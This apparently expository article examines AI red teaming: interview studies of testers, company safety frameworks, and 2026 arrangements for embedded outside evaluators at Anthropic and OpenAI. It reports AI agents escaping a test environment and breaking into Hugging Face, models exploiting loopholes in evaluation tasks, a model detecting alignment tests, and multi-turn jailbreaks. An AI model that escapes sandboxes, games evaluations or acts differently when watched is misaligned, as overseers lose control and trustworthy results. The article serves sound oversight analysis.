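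Another tester's team broke into an AI weather-forecasting system through a back door, paused its connected sensors, and generated reports of disasters that had not happened. The leaders at first liked the fake reports, which they thought might attract attention on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not fix it.

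Both testers worked for outsourcing firms, so their accounts are evidence about second-party testing. Hiring outsiders did not remove the pressure. A contractor who hopes for more work has a reason to please the client, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did.

In-house staff gave milder examples in their interviews. An engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up said early results fell short of what Apple's App Store required, which put the team under a lot of pressure. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. An outside requirement like Apple's may help testers, since a director cannot waive it.

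Testers may also be too junior to insist on a finding. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. In another case, the whole red team was four part-time interns. A project can need more people to repair flaws than to find them, so the difference in numbers may be harmless. The difference in rank is more worrying, because an intern will find it hard to argue with a senior engineer who calls a flaw trivial.

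The work can also drive people off the team, which then loses what they have learned about the system. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support to staff who looked at disturbing material. At one company, men who disliked testing for AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

### Keyword lists and familiar defences

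A risk-management expert described a minimal test he ran on a government chatbot. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor public opinion online, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four people each monitored their own part of a similar list, and their discussions did not go beyond it. This kind of test can show that a system avoids certain words, but it would miss a dangerous answer that used none of them.

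A tester at an e-commerce company said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, so that regulators would focus on another company. Ren and colleagues treat the remark as ironic, but she also gave a commercial reason, saying that the safest company would give its customers a worse experience.

Inertia is subtler because it can affect even people who are trying hard. One participant said that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines, fall into the defenders' traps and become less creative. He was a university researcher, so he may have been describing other people's work. His point qualifies the usual argument for in-house testing, that insiders know the system best. That knowledge could help them find flaws in the parts they understand but lead them to neglect the rest.

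The risk-management expert had the opposite experience. His manager told the team to use its imagination and avoid attacks already described online, on the assumption that engineers would have fixed those. That assumption is risky because a fix may be incomplete or stop working in a later version.

Bringing in specialists did not always make up for a lack of contact with users. Psychologists advised one company on a therapy chatbot and supplied standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when the chatbot sent them, so the company had to shorten them. When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers, such as teenagers, people who believe things easily, or the platform's customers.

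### Researchers who build the test sets

University researchers usually have no product to launch, so their habits help show which problems can arise without commercial pressure. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people in eight countries who create or reuse sets of prompts for red teaming. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students.

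Nineteen of the 22 used only single prompts to test models, which leaves out a well-known way to get around a model's safeguards. One of the three who studied longer conversations explained that a model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions, then provide them after several exchanges in which the user hides the purpose.

Ten participants reused existing test sets, and so adopted other people's decisions about what counts as harm. They rarely questioned the categories of harm, though they sometimes noticed other problems. One found that most of the harmful requests in BeaverTails, a popular collection, were rewordings of one another. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them.

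Even careful people had trouble deciding what was harmful. A researcher working abroad could not tell whether to count prompts about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law there differed from the law in his home country. Another asked a model in English and Chinese whether using a phone for a long time would affect his eyesight. The English answer was that he would inevitably ruin his eyes and might as well go blind now, while the Chinese answer was not to worry and to use his phone freely. A team working in one language would have seen only one of these failures.

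The two groups of interviewees differed most over automation. Of 15 red teamers asked in the Chinese study, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which participants described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. In the later study, using AI models to judge results was standard practice. Scale probably explains much of the difference. One participant had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats, too many for people to read. Most of the researchers interviewed in the later study still trusted human judgement more, and eight used it at some stage.

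Organisations in the Chinese study often consulted specialists, though the advice did not always suit the product. By contrast, none of the 22 researchers had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming, although several thought such help would be valuable. One pointed out that it takes a professional to judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas are accurate.

The two groups do different jobs, so these findings are compatible. A company testing a therapy chatbot has an obvious reason to consult a psychologist, while a student developing a general method of attack may not know which expert to ask. In both studies, however, many testers worked from someone else's definition of harm, and few involved the people who would use the system.

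### How far the interviews can be trusted

Two of the 17 people in the Chinese study described bosses who wanted the defenders to win. Even if Ren and colleagues had chosen participants at random from everyone who does this work, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 36%. They did not choose at random, so that range understates the uncertainty. People who recommend each other may have similar experiences. The first two interviewees may even have been colleagues, since both tested for racial and religious bias in teams of eight at a technology company.

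The accounts also come only from the testers. A manager might remember asking them to be polite when they remember being told to be less harsh. On the other hand, testers who still depend on an employer may leave out the worst examples.

Neither study can show whether the same things happen at the largest US laboratories. The long keyword lists reflect Chinese rules about content, and the interviewees included a geology researcher and a fashion-app engineer as well as people at larger technology companies. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who note that much red teaming in companies is confidential, invited 16 people from industry, and only three agreed to take part. The e-commerce tester thought that market leaders such as Microsoft and Baidu were freer to take security seriously than companies trying to catch up. If she is right, the pressure may be weaker at the market leaders, but she was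 judging them from outside.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who test AI systems at Microsoft, published lessons from red teaming more than 100 products. Their paper is a useful guide to technique, but unlike anonymous interviewees, they were writing publicly about their own employer, and they thanked Microsoft's "thought leadership team" for making the publication possible. Staff could hardly use such a paper to complain that a manager had told them to stop. A confidential survey of every red teamer at several large laboratories would be a better way to learn how common such orders are.

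### What published reports left out

Document reviews cover the big companies missing from the interviews. The best-known is a 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues, now mainly of historical interest. Feffer and colleagues searched company reports and news stories and found six red-teaming exercises. Five each tested one company's model or product: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was the public event at DEF CON. They also classified 104 research papers.

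The purpose of an exercise was often vague. Some organisations looked for a specific danger, such as a risk to national security, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. The papers varied just as much. In 69, researchers studied only harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and in 19 they studied only harms that Feffer and colleagues considered unacceptable in any setting, such as leaking private information. The survey included papers on jailbreaking whose writers may not have called their work red teaming, so it may exaggerate how loosely people used the term.

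Reporting was uneven too. Organisations published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. In one of these they released all 38,961 attacks, and in the other two only a selection. They often gave few details of their fixes, so it was hard to tell whether they had dealt with the problems. None disclosed the full cost of the work.

All six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. However, companies mostly publish such reports about models they have released, so a search of published reports would probably miss a cancelled launch. Feffer and colleagues suspect that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release, because of their conflicting interests, while outside teams might recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. Their six cases cannot test this, since the published accounts did not include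 the testers' recommendations.

Feffer and colleagues warned that presenting red teaming as a solution to every risk came close to "security theater", but they did not conclude that it was useless. In every case they reviewed, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They also accepted that companies might be testing effectively in private.

In 2025, Majumdar and colleagues wrote that the field still had no agreement on the scope, structure or criteria of red teaming, and repeated the concern that some of it is done for show. They based this on earlier research, so it is not independent confirmation. System cards have grown much longer since 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 survey on the newer ones.

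### What companies promise to do

System cards describe past tests, while plans for future ones appear in safety frameworks, the policies in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the company does not mention a practice, 25% that it partially addresses it, and 100% that it commits to it in exemplary detail. Vague wording such as "we may consider" earns less than a firm promise. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

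The criteria closest to the aims of red teaming produced these scores:

| Company | Open-ended search for unknown risks | Outsiders repeat tests of dangerous abilities | Outsiders verify safeguards against misuse | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 50% | 10% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| G42 | 7% | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
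| Microsoft | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 10% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| xAI | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The first column covers discovery, which means finding kinds of risk that a company has not already listed. Nine of the twelve companies promised no process for this, and the other three barely touched on it. A company could improve its score on most criteria by copying a competitor, but on this one it would have almost nothing to copy. An early version of OpenAI's framework had done better. It included a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk and acknowledged that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete.

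The scores for outside testing are higher but uneven. Anthropic promised roughly yearly third-party reviews, but these would check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. OpenAI promised outside stress tests of its safeguards but left itself room to decide when they were needed. All twelve companies scored 0% for a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

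Developers can also weaken their commitments. In February 2025 xAI committed to having external red teams test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give vetted outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications.

The grades call for some caution. Stelling and her colleagues work or have worked at SaferAI, which helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 received the highest score for outside audits. The group disclosed this connection and published the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check it. The scores are also becoming outdated. The group revised the paper in 2026 but still graded Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

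### Reading a silence

A company could reply that it may do testing its framework doesn't mention, either for security reasons or because a policy document has to be short. OpenAI's score supports this reply. It got 0% for open-ended search, although its outside testers had explored GPT-4o freely and discovered the voice imitation. Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies promised in their frameworks. They knew Anthropic had described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper but could not tell whether it still did any.

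The law may also encourage companies to say less about their testing. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, so a company can lower its risk of fines by promising less in that framework, even if it tests just as much.

If a company doesn't mention a good practice, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the practice when companies that have it usually mention it. As an invented example, suppose 60% of companies that use outside red teams say so in their frameworks, and 5% of companies that don't use them promise to anyway. Then 40% of the companies that use outside red teams don't mention them, and neither do 95% of the other companies, so an omission divides the odds that a company uses them by about 2.4. If 95% of the companies that use outside red teams mentioned them, an omission would divide the odds by 19.

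Security is a strong reason to withhold a working jailbreak or a biologist's notes, so readers can infer almost nothing from their absence. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of testers, the hours they worked or the areas they did not test. Feffer and colleagues thought the cost of an exercise would be fairly safe to publish, and wanted developers to name the important risks that testers had knowingly left out. Lack of space can justify omitting such details from a short policy, but hardly from a system card that runs to hundreds of pages.

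The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a lack of findings from red teaming does not mean the risks are low, and questions how reliable and reproducible the practice is. It adds that testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise a test or exploit loopholes in it, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes red teaming as effective at finding vulnerabilities, but notes that red teams sometimes miss them and that systems in which several AI agents interact are especially hard to test.

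Written promises can also overstate what a company does. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues point out that without independent audits, outsiders cannot distinguish a company that tests well but writes little from one that promises a lot and does not follow through.

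## Access, payment and publication terms for outside evaluators

Between November 2025 and December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work in their offices, with company laptops and some access to internal records and staff. These embedded evaluators can learn far more than people who only send prompts to a model. They also depend more on the company, which decides who comes in, what they see and how long they stay.

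### From prompts to internal records

Under the contract extracts that OpenAI published in November 2025, the confidential information an assessor must protect includes the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract. An assessor might therefore need permission to publish a finding, and also to tell readers which terms limited the work. One extract, however, lifts the restrictions after two years for anything that is not a trade secret, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on publicly released versions of OpenAI's technology.

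In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI asked evaluators to report which claim they were testing, the exact system and budget they used, and how they had checked for misleading results. In one of its examples, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited loopholes in some of the tasks it had passed, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those successes were excluded.

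In the other example, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause its developers to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found clear signs in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, that it suspected an alignment test. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have had no reason to doubt this result.

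The guidance covers method, but not who should choose or pay evaluators or control what they publish. OpenAI also left open how outsiders should test whether a model is misaligned. Within months, the companies and their evaluators were negotiating over all of these questions.

### The promises of September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to Reuters, they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, so if they had stopped after two days, they would have based their report on incomplete records.

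The investigators praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. They also disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting the report.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" on 12 September, and the company endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that later that month the company listed four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work, including time for the developer to fix problems before publication.

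At the end of September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that included independent evaluation among its four safety measures. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord did not specify how the evaluations should work, so the companies and evaluators had to settle that between themselves.

### A business partner as evaluator

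Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with the firm's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic had already announced a joint business group with Accenture in December 2025, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

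A developer's payment to an evaluator creates one conflict of interest, and the joint business adds another. If Faculty published a damaging report on Claude, Faculty's parent company could find Claude harder to sell. This second conflict would remain even if the fee never depended on the result. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. A large consulting firm can supply more people than a small non-profit, which may be part of its appeal.

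A group of evaluators published an open letter that September arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed the letter, which also calls for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Many of the people making these demands would benefit, since a ban on commercial ties would exclude some of the non-profits' larger competitors. But the demand for control over findings would apply to any evaluator, whoever paid for the work.

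### Who has the last word

If a developer must approve the whole report before publication, it can block the conclusions. If it can only remove confidential details, the conclusions survive, although readers may lose the evidence for them. Readers are better informed if the evaluator can also tell them that something was removed and whether there was a good reason.

METR has worked under several versions of these terms. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final version. In its spring report on four companies, METR said the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. When METR and Redwood later tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, they gave the company a 61-page report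 and the public a broad summary. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after their public promises. The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. One source said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

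Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The evaluators of its monitoring system did not have the right to disclose this, though they had agreed their terms earlier.

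Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and some of the apparent contradiction may have arisen because the negotiations were changing from day to day. But Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI confirmed that it would remove material from reports.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

While OpenAI was negotiating with evaluators, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni was also involved in it. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. He does not say whether he thinks OpenAI was justified.

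Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that they had followed the working norms of the time, under which the company encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations. They deny being the source of a leak to the news site The Information, and say the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak. Balesni later said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public pledge.

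These accounts don't establish who was right about the information shared. A company has to be able to discipline staff who reveal real secrets. But whoever was right, employees who don't know what they're allowed to share may decide to tell evaluators nothing. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing a clear rule. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, concludes more broadly that the dismissals show the danger of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so this view is informed but hardly neutral.

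### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR could not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Otherwise, Anthropic staff could share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026).

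Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can publicly say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing what was redacted. METR's rights under these terms are much stronger than those in OpenAI's 2025 contracts. Readers still may not see the evidence, as happened when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment of its research.

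Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute.

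SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review. A trial period lets both sides correct misunderstandings, but it also gives an evaluator a reason to be agreeable in its first report.

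Anthropic says an outside evaluator of advanced models needs expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Accenture seems unlikely to meet the independence condition because it has a joint business with Anthropic. SecureBio cannot yet publish without prior restrictions.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected, in comments collected by Global Security Mag, that banks get whole teams of rotating examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. METR is also at Anthropic by invitation, without the regulatory powers that support bank examiners.

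### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR and Apollo, it chose Transluce, a non-profit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The table compares their work with METR's at Anthropic.

| Agreement | What the evaluators examine | People or time | What they can publish | Aims it serves best |
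|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | Findings without approval, with redactions in set categories | Independent assessment, discovery |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, after redaction | Stress testing, independent assessment |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and perhaps the monitoring system later | One training run at first | Findings, after redaction | Discovery, then stress testing |
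| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Findings on released models only, after redaction | Independent assessment |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Embedded interpretability researchers | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's staff | Domain expertise, discovery |

Apollo Research will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Under the 2025 contract, Apollo would probably have needed OpenAI's permission to explain those limits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará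 investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run, but it could miss a problem that arose in another run. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed.

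The clearest published terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or straight to the committee if that route isn't enough.

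Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, which could work well if it acts on them. But the public will learn nothing about the model and has no other way to study it. An internal model can still cause harm outside the company, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

Goodfire is helping OpenAI more than assessing it. OpenAI expects to use Goodfire's findings to debug training and improve safety, which serves discovery well and needs little independence. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Hiring specialists to fix a model is fine, but including them among four independent assessors makes the group look more like an audit than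 it is. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

### What staff can tell an evaluator

Many critics of the agreements focused on access to OpenAI's staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with staff that OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

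Even after a permitted conversation, Apollo cannot publish what an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistaken guess published. But when only a few people know about a problem, asking the company to confirm it could reveal who talked.

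Suppose that five of a company's 500 employees know about a serious failure that isn't in the records. An evaluator who interviews 20 employees chosen at random has about a 19% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company chooses the 20, it may leave out all five, perhaps without realizing that they know about the failure.

Now suppose employees can approach the evaluator privately, and each of the five has a 30% chance of doing so. The chance that the evaluator hears from at least one is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If having to go through their employer first cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance of hearing from at least one falls to about 23%. Recent dismissals could also deter people from coming forward. Colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only approximate, but a private way for staff to come forward may be more useful than many extra interviews. METR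 proposed private staff interviews in October, the day before Anthropic announced its access.

OpenAI replied that there are no agreed standards for embedded evaluation and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It said it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who led the 2024 paper that set out the four aims, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce, which has agreed to the terms, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

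Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what outsiders examine. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms it criticises largely match those the evaluators themselves published.

According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo may not be able to reach a firm conclusion on all four claims. The right to explain limits has already helped readers, who know before the reports appear that a finding of no subversion might cover only a small part of what OpenAI does.

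### Trade secrets

The companies have a reasonable case for some secrecy, since leaked training methods could help less careful competitors catch up. But a person with experience of such negotiations told Reuters that judging the risk may require the same information. An evaluator can hardly explain why training made a model deceptive without describing the training.

The companies and evaluators have discussed having employees monitor embedded teams, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Monitoring could prevent leaks, but it would also discourage staff from speaking candidly. The ban would be reasonable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and no evaluator could compare the two from the inside.

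Technology can protect both sides' secrets in tests that use fixed prompts. In AVERI's hidden-prompt pilot with Google DeepMind, both sides approved the software, and then the encrypted prompts and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) entered a sealed computing environment. AVERI never saw the weights, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade its results. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The public therefore learned little about the model. This method also can't replace an interview or a search through training records.

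A delay before publication is easier to justify, because a developer needs time to repair a weakness before criminals read about it. Letting the evaluator publish after a fixed period, whether or not the weakness is repaired, would keep the developer from using repairs to postpone bad news indefinitely.

### A small pool of evaluators

Few people can do this work, and many of them know one another. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo, Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Korbak worked at Anthropic. Apollo has also published several pieces of joint research with OpenAI, including tests of training OpenAI designed to prevent scheming. If that training failed, Apollo might have to revise its own earlier work.

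An evaluator who used to work with the developer's staff knows which documents to ask for and is harder to mislead. But evaluators who have friends at the company, or may later want a job there, may find it hard to call its work inadequate. They may also share its assumptions about which risks matter. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which address individual interests but not shared assumptions. Adding one or two people from fields such as accident investigation or financial auditing would help more with those assumptions, although they would need time to learn the technology.

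Developers also influence the agenda by deciding which questions evaluators can investigate. OpenAI describes its first assessments as complementing its safety cases, so they mostly test claims the company already makes. Such tests are useful for checking those claims but less useful for finding dangers the company has not considered. Developers could reduce this influence by reserving part of every assessment, perhaps a quarter of the time, for questions the evaluators choose after they arrive.

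### Paying, choosing and licensing evaluators

Some proposed reforms would give readers more information about an assessment without changing who controls it. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Transluce's assessment, based on six weeks with selected material, is closest to the first level, while METR's, which included interviews and access to internal systems at Anthropic, is closer to the second. Neither reaches the third or fourth level, which are designed to catch deliberate deception. Transluce will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make its terms easier to compare with other evaluators'.

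If every large developer contributed to a common fund, Anthropic would no longer pay Accenture directly, though the two would still have their joint business. The fund would change less for METR and Transluce, which already refuse payment from developers for this work. It could help them hire more people, but it couldn't provide the access they need. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own money, but non-profits can then take on only as much work as their donors will support, and the donors may have their own views about AI.

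Having a third party assign evaluators would deal more directly with their dependence on developers for access. A public body could choose the evaluator and set a minimum level of access. The developer could object to particular people on security grounds, but an official would decide whether the objection was sound. Evaluators could then publish a harsh report without worrying about losing the next invitation. Assignment was part of the reform that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. However, there are so few AI evaluators that the same two or three organisations might end up evaluating every company.

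Licensing could increase the number of outside evaluators by showing new firms what skills and independence they need, or reduce it if the requirements were too strict. A regulator could withdraw the licences of evaluators that leaked secrets or overlooked obvious faults. The penalty for leaks might persuade developers to share more. But if developers could choose among licensed evaluators, the evaluators would still have a reason to be lenient.

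### What the law requires

All of the 2026 embedding agreements are voluntary. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The act does not require developers to use outside evaluators or to give them any particular access, so a developer could comply by reporting that outsiders were not involved.

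The European code of practice requires independent evaluators but makes an exception for companies that cannot find any. The fewer evaluators there are, the easier it is for a company to claim that exception.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill in the United States, would go further. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, it would require larger developers to publish a safety framework and have an independent audit of their compliance every year. The very largest would also have to retain an independent verifier. A commentary in Fortune (2026) explains that the verifier would judge whether the framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, while a compliance auditor checks only whether the company followed it.

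The commentary argues that the bill would create a market for verification and draw engineers, auditors and eventually insurers into a field where most of the expertise is still inside AI companies. This would expand the small pool of verifiers, though not immediately, since people need time to learn the work. But as with licensing, verifiers would still have a reason to be lenient if developers could choose and pay them.

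Legal pressure can also make companies more guarded. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, in the week OpenAI announced its four agreements, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control of its models, citing 80 incidents. A company in that position has reason to welcome evaluators, because they show that it takes the problem seriously, but also to limit what they write down, because the state might use their findings in court. A law that guaranteed evaluators a minimum of access would leave the company less room to impose such limits.
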